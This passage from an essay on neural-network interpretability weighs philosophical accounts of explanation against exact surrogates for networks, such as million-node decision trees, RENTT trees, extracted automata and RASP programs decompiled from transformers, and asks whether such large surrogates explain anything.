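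Pragmatists about explanation reject this separation of explanation from understanding. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) summarises their view that people want different things from an explanation in different contexts, so no explanation is ideal in every context. Erasmus and colleagues reply that understanding something requires being able to explain it, but this doesn't imply that explaining it requires understanding it. Their logic is right, but it rules out only one argument for the pragmatist's conclusion. A pragmatist can still insist that suiting an audience is part of what makes something an explanation.

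Erasmus and colleagues separate explanation from understanding, and define interpretation as turning an explanation into one that is easier to understand. The new explanation may be local, covering only some of the cases. For the network that computes absolute values, someone interested only in positive inputs can replace "return the absolute value of x" with "return x". An interpretation can also be approximate, as when researchers train a small decision tree to imitate a network, or isomorphic, with the same structure as the original in a more familiar form.

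A tree with a million nodes that exactly restates a network would be an attempt at isomorphic interpretation. Erasmus and colleagues are fairly cautious about such trees. They note that distilling useful networks into trees tends to produce very large ones, and that as the tree becomes more accurate, it loses whatever understanding came from simplifying, leaving only the benefit of a different kind of model. An exact match between tree and network doesn't make the tree understandable, just as someone may understand an English sentence but not its exact translation into another language. The tree is an explanation, but it is a successful interpretation only if its user finds it easier to understand than the network.

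Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, compares decision trees with linear models, which multiply each input by a fixed weight and add up the results. Someone who knows how a linear model responds to changes at one point knows how it responds everywhere. But a reader cannot infer a tree's behaviour in one region from its behaviour in another, so they have to grasp how the tree divides up all the possible inputs. Räz concludes that only small trees are interpretable, and that interpretability declines gradually as a tree grows.

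But the large tree can also be interpreted further. If it is balanced, a tree with about a million nodes has only 19 tests on each path, so a local interpretation can explain any single output with 19 conditions, some of which may be unnecessary. *Should Explanations Omit the Details?* divides an explanation into a basis, which states what happened, and a link, which states what follows from it. If Bob's cough annoyed a conductor, and anyone else's would have too, then "if someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed" is a more informative link than "if Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed", because it covers more cases. In the same way, if three of the 19 conditions are enough to fix the output, a rule that mentions only those three covers more inputs than the full path does. This reason to prefer short rules does not depend on the limits of human memory. It is also compatible with the indefeasibility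 thesis, because the longer rule is still true and entails the output.

### Whether networks are explainable by unification

In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* (2022), Prasetya objected that Erasmus and colleagues had left out an influential fifth account, Philip Kitcher's unificationism. It holds that science explains by deriving many phenomena from the same few patterns of argument. A pattern is an argument with blanks and instructions for filling them. In Newtonian mechanics, physicists fill the blanks with masses, positions, velocities and forces, and use the same few laws to derive the orbits of planets, the paths of projectiles and the tides.

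A set of patterns unifies more if it covers a wider range of phenomena, needs fewer kinds of premises, and puts tighter restrictions on what can fill the blanks. The restrictions exclude patterns such as "if A then B; A; therefore B", which fit almost any subject. On this account, needing more kinds of premises counts against an explanation, so complexity can make a phenomenon less explainable, and the indefeasibility thesis is false.

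Prasetya then applies the account to the mammogram network. The restrictions are tight, because only pixel values can fill the blanks. But the network covers only breast images, and it has an enormous number of premises, because they include the weight on every connection. One could join them all into one long sentence, but Prasetya dismisses that as gerrymandering. Prasetya concludes that the network is not explainable in the unificationist sense. A million-node tree presumably would not be either.

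Prasetya's way of counting premises is questionable. In the passage Prasetya quotes, Kitcher wants to reduce the number of *types* of facts that science must accept as brute, and a network's weights are all facts of one type. A single pattern, a weighted sum plus a bias passed through a ReLU, describes every unit in every ReLU network. The weights fill the blanks in this pattern, much as masses do in Newton's laws. By this count, a network's arithmetic is highly unified, though it still isn't illuminating. Prasetya could insist on counting every weight separately, but that test would be closer to description length than to Kitcher's account.

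Prasetya also mentions an exception for networks whose weights can be derived from a smaller set of principles. A training script provides such a derivation when a short program can generate its data, so a parity network might count as explainable in the unificationist sense.

In their answer, *Interpretability and Unification*, Erasmus and Brunet (2022) grant that adding a network's details can make a body of theory less unified. They argue that a derivation from such a body of theory is still an explanation, though it may advance understanding less. They add that Kitcher's derivations are all deductive, and that Prasetya has already accepted that complexity does not stop deductive explanations from explaining.

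This works only if belonging to any moderately unified set is enough to make a derivation an explanation. Kitcher required the derivation to belong to the set that unifies our beliefs best, partly to exclude arguments like the one about hexed salt. On that stricter reading, Prasetya's general point against the indefeasibility thesis still holds.

Erasmus and Brunet also argue that unificationism assesses whole theories, not individual explanations, and that machine-learning research already has some unity. Researchers can train many different networks with gradient descent, use the mammogram network's architecture to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and approximate many kinds of network with decision trees. This is true, but it unifies the methods people use on networks. It doesn't let anyone derive what this particular network does with mammograms from a few principles, which is what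 Prasetya found missing. Erasmus and Brunet concede that AI research may not yet have its Newton or Darwin. Three years later, *Evaluating Explanations* still urged researchers to look for law-like principles that would simplify and unify their explanations of networks.

Prasetya shows that the indefeasibility thesis depends on which theory of explanation one accepts, but does not argue that unificationism is the correct theory and acknowledges that it has critics. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) notes that no single account of scientific explanation has won general acceptance, so philosophy of science can't settle which theory is correct. Both sides of the exchange agree that it is better to ask in what sense AI systems are explainable than whether they are.

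### If a giant tree explains, so do the weights

If an unreadable tree explains a network because it entails every output, then the list of weights seems to explain it too. Erasmus and colleagues accept this, since the list of weights is the core of their deductive explanation. The objection doesn't refute their view, but it makes the view less useful to anyone who hopes that an exact surrogate is progress. Researchers already had the weights, so converting the network into a tree would only replace one unreadable explanation with another.

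Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, makes a similar complaint about mechanistic explanation in biology. The textbook explanation of why a neuron releases neurotransmitters after receiving some describes membranes, channels and the flow of ions. Someone could instead divide the neuron into four large chunks and say that each changes the state of the next. This would be a true description of parts and causes, but it would explain very little. A description of what every atom does would also be true. Franklin-Hall calls the division into chunks a carving error and the atomic description a zooming error, and argues that new mechanists have no adequate rule for excluding either. By analogy, explaining a network by listing its weights is probably a zooming error, and explaining it with a tree whose branches cut across the network's working parts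 is a carving error.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports that Carl Craver, one of the best-known new mechanists, accepts that an ideally complete explanation will often be very unwieldy. He also accepts that scientists have legitimate pragmatic reasons to leave details out. Those reasons justify omitting details, but an exact restatement of a network omits nothing about its outputs.

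The best reply is that a restatement can put the computation into a form that lets people ask questions about it and get answers. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) make this idea precise in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They consider models that take a string of bits and output yes or no, and they study how hard it is for a computer to answer various questions about a model's decisions. For example, a bank customer whose application was rejected might want to know the smallest change that would have got it accepted, or whether two facts in it were enough to cause the rejection regardless of the rest. Their worst-case results are as follows.

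| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Single linear test | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs alter the answer? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs settle the answer? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Do some k or fewer inputs settle the answer? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
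| With some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the others give a yes? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For the other entries, no known method achieves this on every model, and most researchers believe none exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones.

A computer can use a tree to answer questions about a network without anyone having to read the tree. For example, it can count the inputs the network accepts. If a path tests d of the n input bits, its leaf covers 2^(n-d) inputs, so the computer adds up this figure for every leaf labelled yes. For black-and-white images of 784 pixels, a tree with a million leaves requires at most a million additions, while trying every image would mean running the network about 10^236 times. To find the smallest change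 to an input that alters the decision, the computer searches the leaves with the opposite label for the one whose path has the fewest tests that the input fails.

These advantages depend on the size of the tree, because Barceló and colleagues measure the work relative to the size of the model. If the tree is exponentially larger than the network, a method that is fast relative to the tree's size can still be too slow to be practical. Counting over the million leaves of the 20-bit parity tree takes as many steps as there are inputs, so it saves no work compared with trying every input.

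Whether counting is tractable also depends on the tests in the tree. The trees that Barceló and colleagues study check one input at a time, while exact conversions of networks typically compare weighted sums with thresholds. A tree with just one such test is the single linear test in the table, for which counting is already #P-complete. A conversion of this kind can therefore be exact, and even tiny, and still leave the counting question intractable. Replacing a large tree with a vote among several small ones is not a safe way to shrink it either, because *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) finds that combining simple models in this way makes them harder to interpret in the same computational sense.

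Some questions remain hard even for ordinary trees. Finding the smallest set of input features that settles one decision is NP-complete, and *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) traces the difficulty to the exponential number of sets that may need checking. But finding the smallest set that settles the decision for every input takes only polynomial time for trees. The reply to the triviality objection therefore has to name a question, and it succeeds when the new form makes that question easier to answer and the surrogate's size doesn't cancel the gain. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability. Someone with a tree that passes this test may still get correct answers without understanding how the network reaches its decisions.

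### How much of the disagreement is about a word

In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers counts a dispute as verbal if it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression means. In his example, from William James, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving to stay on the far side. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means, and once people settle that, they have nothing left to argue about.

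Much of the argument about oversized surrogates is over what to call an "explanation". Erasmus and colleagues agree with Prasetya that a network's weights entail its outputs, that hardly anyone could follow the derivation, and that a more unified one would be better. If they all used "explanation" for any correct derivation from law-like premises, they would agree that the mammogram network's outputs have explanations. Many supporters of the compression view could likewise accept that a million-leaf tree is an "explanation" in this thin sense, but not one worth having.

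Chalmers points out that the meaning of a word matters when laws and contracts contain it. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) lists the European Union's AI Act among the rules that require explainability in automated decision-making. Such a rule would be useless if a bank could comply by sending a rejected applicant a file of weights. The broad definition that Erasmus and colleagues defend would be a poor choice for such a rule, and they do not recommend it for this purpose. They want people to demand interpretability, which requires someone to convert the explanation into one that its particular user can understand.

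Disagreement remains about whether any kind of understanding is independent of the person who has it. Prasetya says that unificationists recognise an objective kind, which comes from organising many facts efficiently, while Erasmus and colleagues treat understanding as at least partly psychological. The parity example supports Prasetya on this point. The short program brings a million answers under one rule and the tree does not, and this difference would exist even if nobody read either one.

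A definition of "explanation" also cannot settle whether a surrogate's steps match the network's, or whether the surrogate makes a given question easier to answer. A surrogate may do well on one and badly on the other. For example, an exact decision tree that tests one pixel at a time could let a computer quickly count the images the network accepts, without describing any of the steps the network takes to accept them.

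## What exact conversions of networks into decision trees provide

Exact conversions usually produce trees that test weighted sums of pixels rather than single pixels, which lets each tree follow the network unit by unit. The engineering case for exact conversion is that a surrogate fitted to samples can give a different output from the network's on the input someone asks about.

### Converting a two-layer network by hand

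The absolute-value network had one layer, so each test looked directly at the input. In a deeper network, later units read the outputs of earlier ones, and the conversion has to rewrite their tests in terms of the inputs. Suppose a network takes two numbers, x and y, and computes

h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(y), g = ReLU(2·h1 - h2), output = 3·g + 1.

The tree first tests whether x is above 0 to determine whether h1 is on, then tests y in the same way for h2. Each path then determines how g's input depends on x and y. The third test checks whether that input is above 0, and the leaf gives the output as a formula in x and y.

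| h1 | h2 | Test for g | Leaf if g is on | Leaf if g is off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2x - y > 0 | 6x - 3y + 1 | 1 |
| on | off | 2x > 0 (always true here) | 6x + 1 | impossible |
| off | on | -y > 0 (never true here) | impossible | 1 |
| off | off | 0 > 0 (never true) | impossible | 1 |

Only five of the eight conceivable leaves can occur. For x = 2 and y = 1, all three units are on and the leaf gives 12 - 3 + 1 = 10, as the network does.

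In larger networks, the same substitution is a matrix multiplication. Let W_0, W_1 and so on be the weight matrices of successive layers, and let A_i be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer i that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Then

D_0 = W_0 and D_i = W_i A_i D_(i-1).

Multiplying the input by a row of D_0 gives the weighted sum that a first-layer unit receives, and multiplying it by a row of D_1 gives the sum for a second-layer unit. The tree compares each sum with zero. The last D is the leaf's formula. An extra input fixed at 1 accounts for the biases. On the path where all three units in the example are on, D_1 is (2, -1) and D_2 is (6, -3), leaving out the constant term in each.

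These trees are more mechanistically faithful than trees fitted to a network's outputs. A path gives the exact value that every unit receives, layer by layer, so it passes the test that Ayonrinde and Jaburi set for intermediate values. Monke and colleagues write that their trees have the same "inner" logic as the networks. But the network has a single unit g with one pair of weights, while the tree needs a separate test for g on every branch. Jaakkola and Lee show in *Locally Constant Networks* that M units are enough to represent a tree with 2^M leaves because the branches share the units' weights, so a network can be a very compact way to represent a large tree.

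### Rule lists and other early conversions

Nguyen and colleagues (2020) paired their exact conversion with a second algorithm, which learns a tree from the last hidden layer and then works back through the weights to the inputs. The exact tree preserved the network's behaviour better, but the learned tree was smaller. They considered the network compact but opaque, and expected to make it more readable by converting it into longer, high-fidelity rules. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) extended the equivalence to convolutional networks, but reported computational advantages only for small networks.

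*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) converts networks into lists of rules that test one input at a time. Its example is a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour and size. One of the network's two hidden units computes ReLU(4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big - 5), and the other is no clearer. The exact rule, that a tomato is ripe if it is red and either medium or big, is easier to understand than the weights.

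They then ran the method on four public datasets, using networks with six and three hidden units. The table gives the number of rules for a positive answer in each case. The parameter counts follow from the layer sizes.

| Dataset | Possible inputs | Network parameters | Exact rules | Rules matching a training case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 108,864 | 277 | 12,802 | 553 |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 199 | 2,064 | 134 |
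| Nursery | 12,960 | 193 | 280 | 242 |
| Cars | 1,728 | 157 | 182 | 163 |

For Adult Income, where the network predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, the exact list is seven times as long as a list that memorises the 1,793 distinct positive cases in the training data. The comparison is a little unfair because the memorised list covers far fewer inputs. The exact list is also long partly because the algorithm makes every rule start with the first feature, then the second, and so on. Lal and Mithal acknowledge that this breaks single rules into several narrower ones.

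Keeping only the 553 rules that match a training case still reproduces the network's answer on 99.2 percent of test cases. But Lal and Mithal's results on the network's mistakes give reason to doubt their conclusion that people can safely prune the lists. For Nursery, the shorter list omits only 38 of 280 rules and agrees with the network on 98.5 percent of all test cases, but on only 53.1 percent of the cases the network gets wrong. The corresponding figure for Cars is 53.8 percent. These percentages are based on few cases because both networks are usually right, but someone debugging a network cares most about its mistakes.

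Researchers have continued to try other symbolic forms. *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) aims for trees whose nodes assign symbols to items of information, and gives the example of one that sorts landscapes into categories such as swamp and savannah. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) uses a logic whose truth values range from 0 to 1. Its first step replaces each ReLU with units whose output cannot exceed 1. A ReLU whose input can reach 2 becomes two such units, and the second switches on where the first levels off. This translation therefore also starts by making the network larger.

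### A tree with more than seven million nodes

Monke and colleagues call their method RENTT, for Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation. RENTT avoids building the complete tree. It runs a dataset through the network, records each sample's activation pattern, and then creates only the nodes that at least one sample reaches.

Eight of the test networks had hidden layers of eight and four units, and their trees had between 39 and 398 nodes. The ninth had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. The table shows some of the results, again with parameter counts calculated from the layer sizes.

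| Task | Hidden units | Network parameters | Tree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of one number | 8 and 4 | 57 | 39 |
| Weighted sum of three numbers | 8 and 4 | 73 | 48 |
| Wine quality | 8 and 4 | 163 | 68 |
| California house prices | 8 and 4 | 113 | 159 |
| Car evaluation | 8 and 4 | 112 | 398 |
| Forest cover type | 64 and 32 | 5,831 | 7,638,684 |

Even the smallest trees are larger than their tasks require. A program can compute an absolute value with two branches, but the network for this task has twelve units, and its tree has a level for each. The weighted sum 4a + b + 0.001c needs no tests, but the network approximates it almost perfectly with several slightly different linear pieces. An exact tree has to represent each piece separately, even though nobody would care about the differences.

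In the forest task, the network uses 54 measurements of a 30-metre square of land in the Rocky Mountains to predict which of seven types of forest covers it. Its three sets of connections have 3,520, 2,080 and 231 parameters, including biases, for a total of 5,831. The tree has about 1,310 nodes for each parameter, or about 7.6 million nodes. Each test needs 54 coefficients and a constant, so writing the tree out in full takes at least 420 million numbers, about 72,000 times as many as the network has, all of which are products and sums of the network's parameters.

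Explaining one decision by following its path through the tree takes nearly as many numbers as the whole network contains. The path has a test for each of the 96 hidden units, which makes 5,280 numbers, and seven formulas at the leaf add 385 more, for a total of 5,665. Paths in a balanced tree of this size would be much shorter.

The leaves don't generalise much either. Every sample passes through one node on each level, and RENTT keeps no empty nodes, so no level is narrower than the one above it. The tree has more than seven million nodes over roughly a hundred levels, so it must have at least 73,000 leaves. With 581,012 samples in the dataset, each leaf covers fewer than eight on average. Erasmus and colleagues could still count each leaf's rule as part of an explanation, but supporters of the compression view would reply that the network encodes all these rules in far less space.

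### Which inputs the exact tree covers

RENTT's trees match the networks' outputs on the training and test data, up to rounding error. The forest network and its tree both classify 88 percent of cases correctly. A tree also matches its network on new inputs whose activation pattern is already in the tree, because a leaf's formula holds throughout its region. But if a new input has a pattern that no sample had, its path ends at a missing branch and the tree produces no output.

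RENTT can add the branch, but only with the original network's weights, so users must keep the network. Monke and colleagues point out that removing only the impossible patterns would make the tree exact for every input, but would take much more time and memory. The share of stored samples that sit alone in their leaf could show how serious the problem is, since it is a standard estimate of the chance that the next sample will have a new pattern.

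The restriction to observed patterns also accounts for much of RENTT's speed. On three small datasets, its running time grew roughly as the number of hidden units raised to a power between 1.3 and 1.5, while the running time of Nguyen and colleagues' exact algorithm grew as about the 19th power. Extrapolating to 10,000 units, Monke and colleagues estimate that RENTT would take between 3 and 30 minutes and use 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. But one of the datasets, Iris, describes only 150 flowers, so its tree can have at most 150 nodes on a level, however large the network. RENTT's running time grows slowly because the data reach few regions, and the network may have vastly more.

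Many of the nodes don't separate any samples. A tree with at most 581,012 leaves has at most 581,011 nodes that separate samples, so at least 6.4 million nodes in the forest tree have only one branch below them. Deleting these would leave fewer than 1.2 million nodes and change no answer on the dataset. But it would also remove a safeguard, because an input that should have taken a missing branch would then get an answer from the wrong leaf.

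### Feature contributions and rival methods

Monke and colleagues write that without further simplification the trees' interpretability "remains theoretical in nature", partly because a tree is about as complex as its network. That understates the problem for the forest task. Monke and colleagues calculate an input's contribution to an output by multiplying the input by its coefficient in the leaf. In the two-layer example with x = 2 and y = 1, x contributes 12 and y contributes -3. Adding the constant 1 gives the output of 10.

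A feature's regional contribution is the average size of its contributions over all the samples at one leaf, and its global contribution is the average of these regional values over the leaves. The global average gives every leaf the same weight, so a region with one unusual sample counts as much as a region with thousands. That seems a poor choice for finding out what usually drives the network's answers.

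The researchers compare RENTT's results with those of several established methods. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs near one input. SHAP uses an idea from game theory to divide the difference between an output and a baseline among the inputs. BreakDown fixes the inputs one at a time and tracks how the average prediction changes. For the absolute-value network, RENTT correctly gives a slope of -1 below zero and 1 above it. SHAP and BreakDown agree with this once the researchers allow for a different baseline, but LIME's values form plateaus or a smooth curve, depending on its settings.

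The differences are much larger elsewhere. Relative to the typical size of the values, the three methods differ from RENTT by 153 to 549 percent on regression tasks and by 1,696 to 10,379 percent on classification tasks. Monke and colleagues treat RENTT's values as the ground truth and conclude that the other methods fail to reproduce them.

That conclusion is too strong, because the methods measure different things. Suppose the output is 4a, the average value of a is 0.1, and a is also 0.1 for this input. RENTT gives a contribution of 0.4. SHAP measures departures from the average, so it gives 0. Both are correct by their own definitions. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that "importance" has several meanings, and they attribute most of the gap in their simplest tests to the different baselines.

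They also apply each method to both a network and its tree. Two models that compute the same function should get the same explanation, but BreakDown's values differed by 226 percent for Iris and 278 percent for Car Evaluation. The researchers treat this as a weakness of the methods, but the cause may instead be that the trees were pruned. Such methods alter or mix samples, which can produce inputs with activation patterns that the pruned tree lacks. This would fit the results for Shapley Effects and SAGE, two methods that estimate global importance. Their values for network and tree differed by less than 18 percent on the small datasets, but by 321 and 141 percent on the forest task. The forest tree has so few samples at each leaf that it is the most likely to be missing branches.

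### What the weights already provide

The coefficients in a leaf show how much the output changes when an input feature increases by one unit. Together they make up the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which any standard machine-learning library can calculate from the weights. Someone who wants the contributions for one input can run the network, calculate this gradient, and multiply it by the input. Regional contributions require grouping the samples by activation pattern, which RENTT does anyway before it builds the tree. Global contributions are averages of the regional ones.

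None of the contributions that Monke and colleagues report required a tree; only the comparison between each network and its tree did. The tree does make the results easy to retrieve, and once it is built, RENTT produces local explanations hundreds or thousands of times faster than LIME or SHAP. The tree also records how many samples fall in each region, which could reveal where the network had little training data, but a list of activation patterns and sample counts would be enough for that.

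The researchers leave some uses for future work. One is measuring how close an input is to the next activation pattern. This doesn't need a tree either, since the matrices for the input's own region give the boundary of every unit. A better candidate is finding the smallest change to an input that would alter the decision, because the search has to cover other regions and a tree lists them. With RENTT's tree, any change found by searching the existing leaves would alter the decision, but a smaller change might lead to a region that the tree leaves out.

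The objection that the weights explain as much as the tree is therefore strong in RENTT's case. Any gain in understanding comes from the short list of contributions rather than the tree, and the list is accurate because a ReLU network is linear within each region. It is unknown whether even these lists help people, and Monke and colleagues suggest a user study to find out.

### Small exact trees for controllers

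In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) build decision trees from controllers, which are networks that score a few possible actions and choose the one with the highest score. The trees match the network exactly on every possible input, and building them requires no dataset. Before adding a branch, the algorithm uses linear programming to check whether any input could satisfy all the conditions on the path, and it omits the branch if none could. Once a path has settled the state of every unit, the tree compares the scores directly, and each leaf names an action.

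Their smallest example has one hidden unit, which computes ReLU(v) from the second of two inputs, v. The scores for the three actions are 0.001, 0 and ReLU(v). The tree first tests whether v is above 0. If it is not, the controller takes action 1. If it is, the tree tests whether v is above 0.001, and the controller takes action 3 if so and action 1 otherwise. This tree has three leaves and is easy to read, but testing only whether v is above 0.001 would give the same actions. The tree has the extra leaf only because the hidden unit switches on at 0.

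Chang and colleagues tested larger controllers on two standard problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and balancing a pole on a cart. Every conversion took less than a minute. They also proved that each layer multiplies the number of leaves by at most the number of activation patterns a single layer can have, which puts an upper limit on the size of the tree.

The controllers' trees stay manageable because the controllers have few inputs. The car's controller has only two, position and velocity. With two layers of 32 units, each layer multiplies the maximum number of leaves by at most 1 + 32 + 496 = 529, and comparing the three actions multiplies it by 4. The tree can therefore have at most 1,119,364 leaves, compared with about 1.8 × 10^19 conceivable activation patterns. The forest network has 54 inputs, so the same limit is almost 2^64 for its first layer alone, which is practically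 no saving.

Control problems may also suit decision trees for other reasons. *dtControl* (2020) reports that trees represent controllers more concisely than lookup tables or binary decision diagrams, which also encode yes-or-no tests. But those controllers did not come from neural networks, so the result shows only that many good controllers can be written as fairly small trees.

Chang and colleagues recommend running the controller with the network, because the tree becomes slower as the network gets deeper. They recommend using the tree to prove properties of the system, which was up to 21 times faster in their tests. The tree for the car has two inputs and three actions, so they can also draw the whole controller as a map of position against velocity, coloured by whether the car accelerates left, accelerates right or idles. A reader can see the policy at a glance without following paths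 through the tree, although the maps become more intricate as the networks get deeper.

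## Whether the size comes from the network or from the language of the surrogate

A surrogate with millions of parts may be large because the network does something complicated, or because the surrogate's language is a clumsy way to write down something simple. The decision tree for the parity of 20 bits is large for the second reason, since an eight-character program computes the same function. In such cases, people on both sides of the debate can agree that a better language would help. They disagree about whether a very long account explains anything when the network itself is complicated.

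### How L* decides how many states it needs

Weiss and colleagues built their automata in 2018 with L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* fills in a table of the network's answers. Each row has the beginning of a string, each column has an ending, and the cell records whether the network accepts the two joined together. Suppose the network accepts balanced brackets nested up to two deep. Part of the table looks like this:

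| Beginning | Add nothing | Add ")" | Add "))" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject | reject |
| ( | reject | accept | reject |
| (( | reject | reject | accept |
| ) | reject | reject | reject |

Two beginnings lead to the same state of the automaton if and only if their rows are identical. These four rows all differ, so the automaton has four states, with one for each depth from 0 to 2 and one for strings that will be rejected whatever ending is added. When a search finds a string on which the automaton and the network disagree, L* adds a new column taken from that string, which can separate rows that were identical before.

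L* separates two states only if adding the same ending to a string from each made the network accept one and reject the other. If L* has found 50 states, no automaton with fewer than 50 can match the network. Further counterexamples can only raise this number, and it may grow without limit, because the network's internal state is a list of continuous numbers and the network may not be equivalent to any finite automaton.

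### Ten states or sixty thousand

An older method, which Omlin and Giles published in 1996, divides the range of each number in the network's internal state into equal intervals. Each combination of intervals is a possible state of the automaton. With two intervals per number, the smallest networks that Weiss and colleagues tested had 2^50 combinations, about a million billion. Two combinations start out as separate states even if the network behaves identically in both.

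Weiss and colleagues compared the methods on nine networks, each trained on a different random language that a ten-state automaton can recognise. With a 30-second limit, L* produced automata with 10 or 11 states for eight of the nine. These agreed with their networks on about 99.9 percent of test strings, including strings of 1,000 symbols. On the same networks, the older method often produced more than 60,000 states in 1,000 seconds without finishing. It was often more than 99 percent accurate on the strings it could classify, but it could classify almost no strings of 1,000 symbols.

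Nearly all of those 60,000 states came from the method. For the ninth network, though, L* had found 155 states when time ran out, and each reflects a real difference in the network's answers. The network scored at least 99.9 percent on held-out strings, so it rarely departs from its ten-state language, but an automaton that reproduces those departures needs at least 145 extra states.

### Networks that learned more than the rule

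Weiss and colleagues found larger excesses of states in networks that seemed perfect. They trained one to recognize strings that contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters scattered among them. An automaton for this rule needs only seven states. The network made no errors on 20,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings, and L* proposed the correct automaton within ten seconds. After another 85 seconds, the search found that the network also accepts "aca11", which breaks the rule. When the extraction stopped at 400 seconds, the automaton had 118 states. It matched the network on every training string and on more than 99.9 percent of other sampled strings.

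The seven-state automaton also matches the network on every training string, because the network makes no mistakes on them. The other 111 states are needed only for unfamiliar strings on which the network breaks the rule. In terms of the two-part code, they are corrections written as states instead of a list of exceptions. Someone who wants to know what the network learned in general can ignore them unless they are also looking for its errors.

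A network trained on simple lists in the JSON data format gave a similar result. The correct rule needs six states, and L* had found 441 when time ran out. Among other errors, the network accepts "[S,", an unclosed list.

The result for email addresses is more worrying. The network classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After about three minutes, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states that did little better than guessing on the training set. The next round of refinement ran out of time, and Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned.

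So an automaton can be large, with a good reason for every state, and still be a poor model of the network. The ordinary rule for email addresses would have matched the network on every training string. L* did worse partly because it isn't given the intended rule and has to build one from counterexamples. The search always returned the shortest counterexample available. Those listed for this network have at most seven characters, while the training strings have up to 34, so the automaton may reflect the network's behavior on short strings much better than on typical ones.

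Weiss and colleagues treat a large automaton as a sign that the network behaves in a complicated way and has probably failed to generalise. This works in their examples because they know the intended rule and how few states it needs. Without that knowledge, they couldn't rule out that the rule itself needs 118 states.

### Balanced brackets at any depth

The number of states can be misleading, because a better network can give a larger automaton. For example, an automaton for brackets nested up to depth d needs d + 2 states: one for each depth from 0 to d, and one for strings that no ending can make valid. A network that had correctly learned to handle 1,000 levels would give an automaton with 1,002 states, while a network that could handle only two levels would give an automaton with four.

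In a language with a counter, one short rule works for any maximum nesting depth d. The rule adds 1 for each opening bracket and subtracts 1 for each closing bracket. It rejects the string if the total ever falls below 0 or rises above d, and otherwise accepts it if the total ends at 0. When d is a million, the automaton needs 1,000,002 states, while the rule only needs to include a seven-digit number. As with the parity tree, this gap grows without limit.

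But the counter describes the rule, which the trained network may not follow. Weiss and colleagues trained one of their recurrent networks on brackets nested up to 11 deep. Their automata copied its behaviour up to depth 8. The search then found an unbalanced string that the network accepts, and the next automaton only resembled a bracket counter. A counter would need added exceptions to describe this network. The automaton is longer, but it can represent the rule and the mistake in the same way.

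### Turning a transformer into a program

The same question arises for transformers, the networks behind modern language models, when the surrogate's language can express counting. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) convert small transformers into programs in RASP, a language introduced by Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav in 2021 whose operations resemble those of a transformer. Earlier researchers had compiled RASP programs into transformers or trained restricted transformers that are easy to convert, but Huang and colleagues start from ordinary transformers trained in the usual way.

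A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and adds information about the token's position. It then updates these lists layer by layer. In each layer, several attention heads move information between positions. A head scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. A small ordinary network then processes each position separately. The transformer adds the outputs of the heads and this network to a running total, which it passes to the next layer.

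Huang and colleagues use a dialect called D-RASP, which has four main instructions:

- `select` scores pairs of positions.
- `aggregate` takes the weighted average.
- `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position.
- `project` turns a result into scores for the possible next tokens.

The running total mixes everything together, and a person usually can't interpret its individual numbers. The translation therefore splits the total into separate variables, one for each route by which information could have arrived. For example, one variable might record which tokens a particular head in the first layer collected, and another might record the positions of those tokens. Most of these variables are easier to read than the running total because their entries correspond to actual tokens or positions.

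This is also why the program grows exponentially with depth. Each head in the next layer can pass on every existing variable as a new one, and calculating a head's scores means comparing every variable with every other. If v variables enter a layer with H heads, the layer needs H × v² `select` lines, H × v `aggregate` lines, and (1 + H) × v lines for functions applied at each position. It passes 2 × (1 + H) × v variables to the next layer. With four heads, each layer has ten times as many variables as the one before, and about a hundred times as many pairs to compare.

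| Layers, with four heads each | Variables at the end | Lines in the program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 56 |
| 2 | 200 | 2,016 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 165,616 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 16,201,616 |

Huang and colleagues report the figures for one and four layers, and their formula gives the other two. Of the 16.2 million lines in the largest program, 16 million are `select` instructions in the last layer. A standard transformer of this shape, with 256 numbers per position, has about 3 million weights in its layers. The program has about five times as many lines as those layers have weights, and many lines contain a whole matrix.

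The number of lines in this exact program depends only on the number of layers and heads, so an untrained four-layer network with the same number of heads would also produce 16,201,616 lines. We therefore can't tell from the program's size whether the network learned something simple or complicated.

### From sixteen million lines to three

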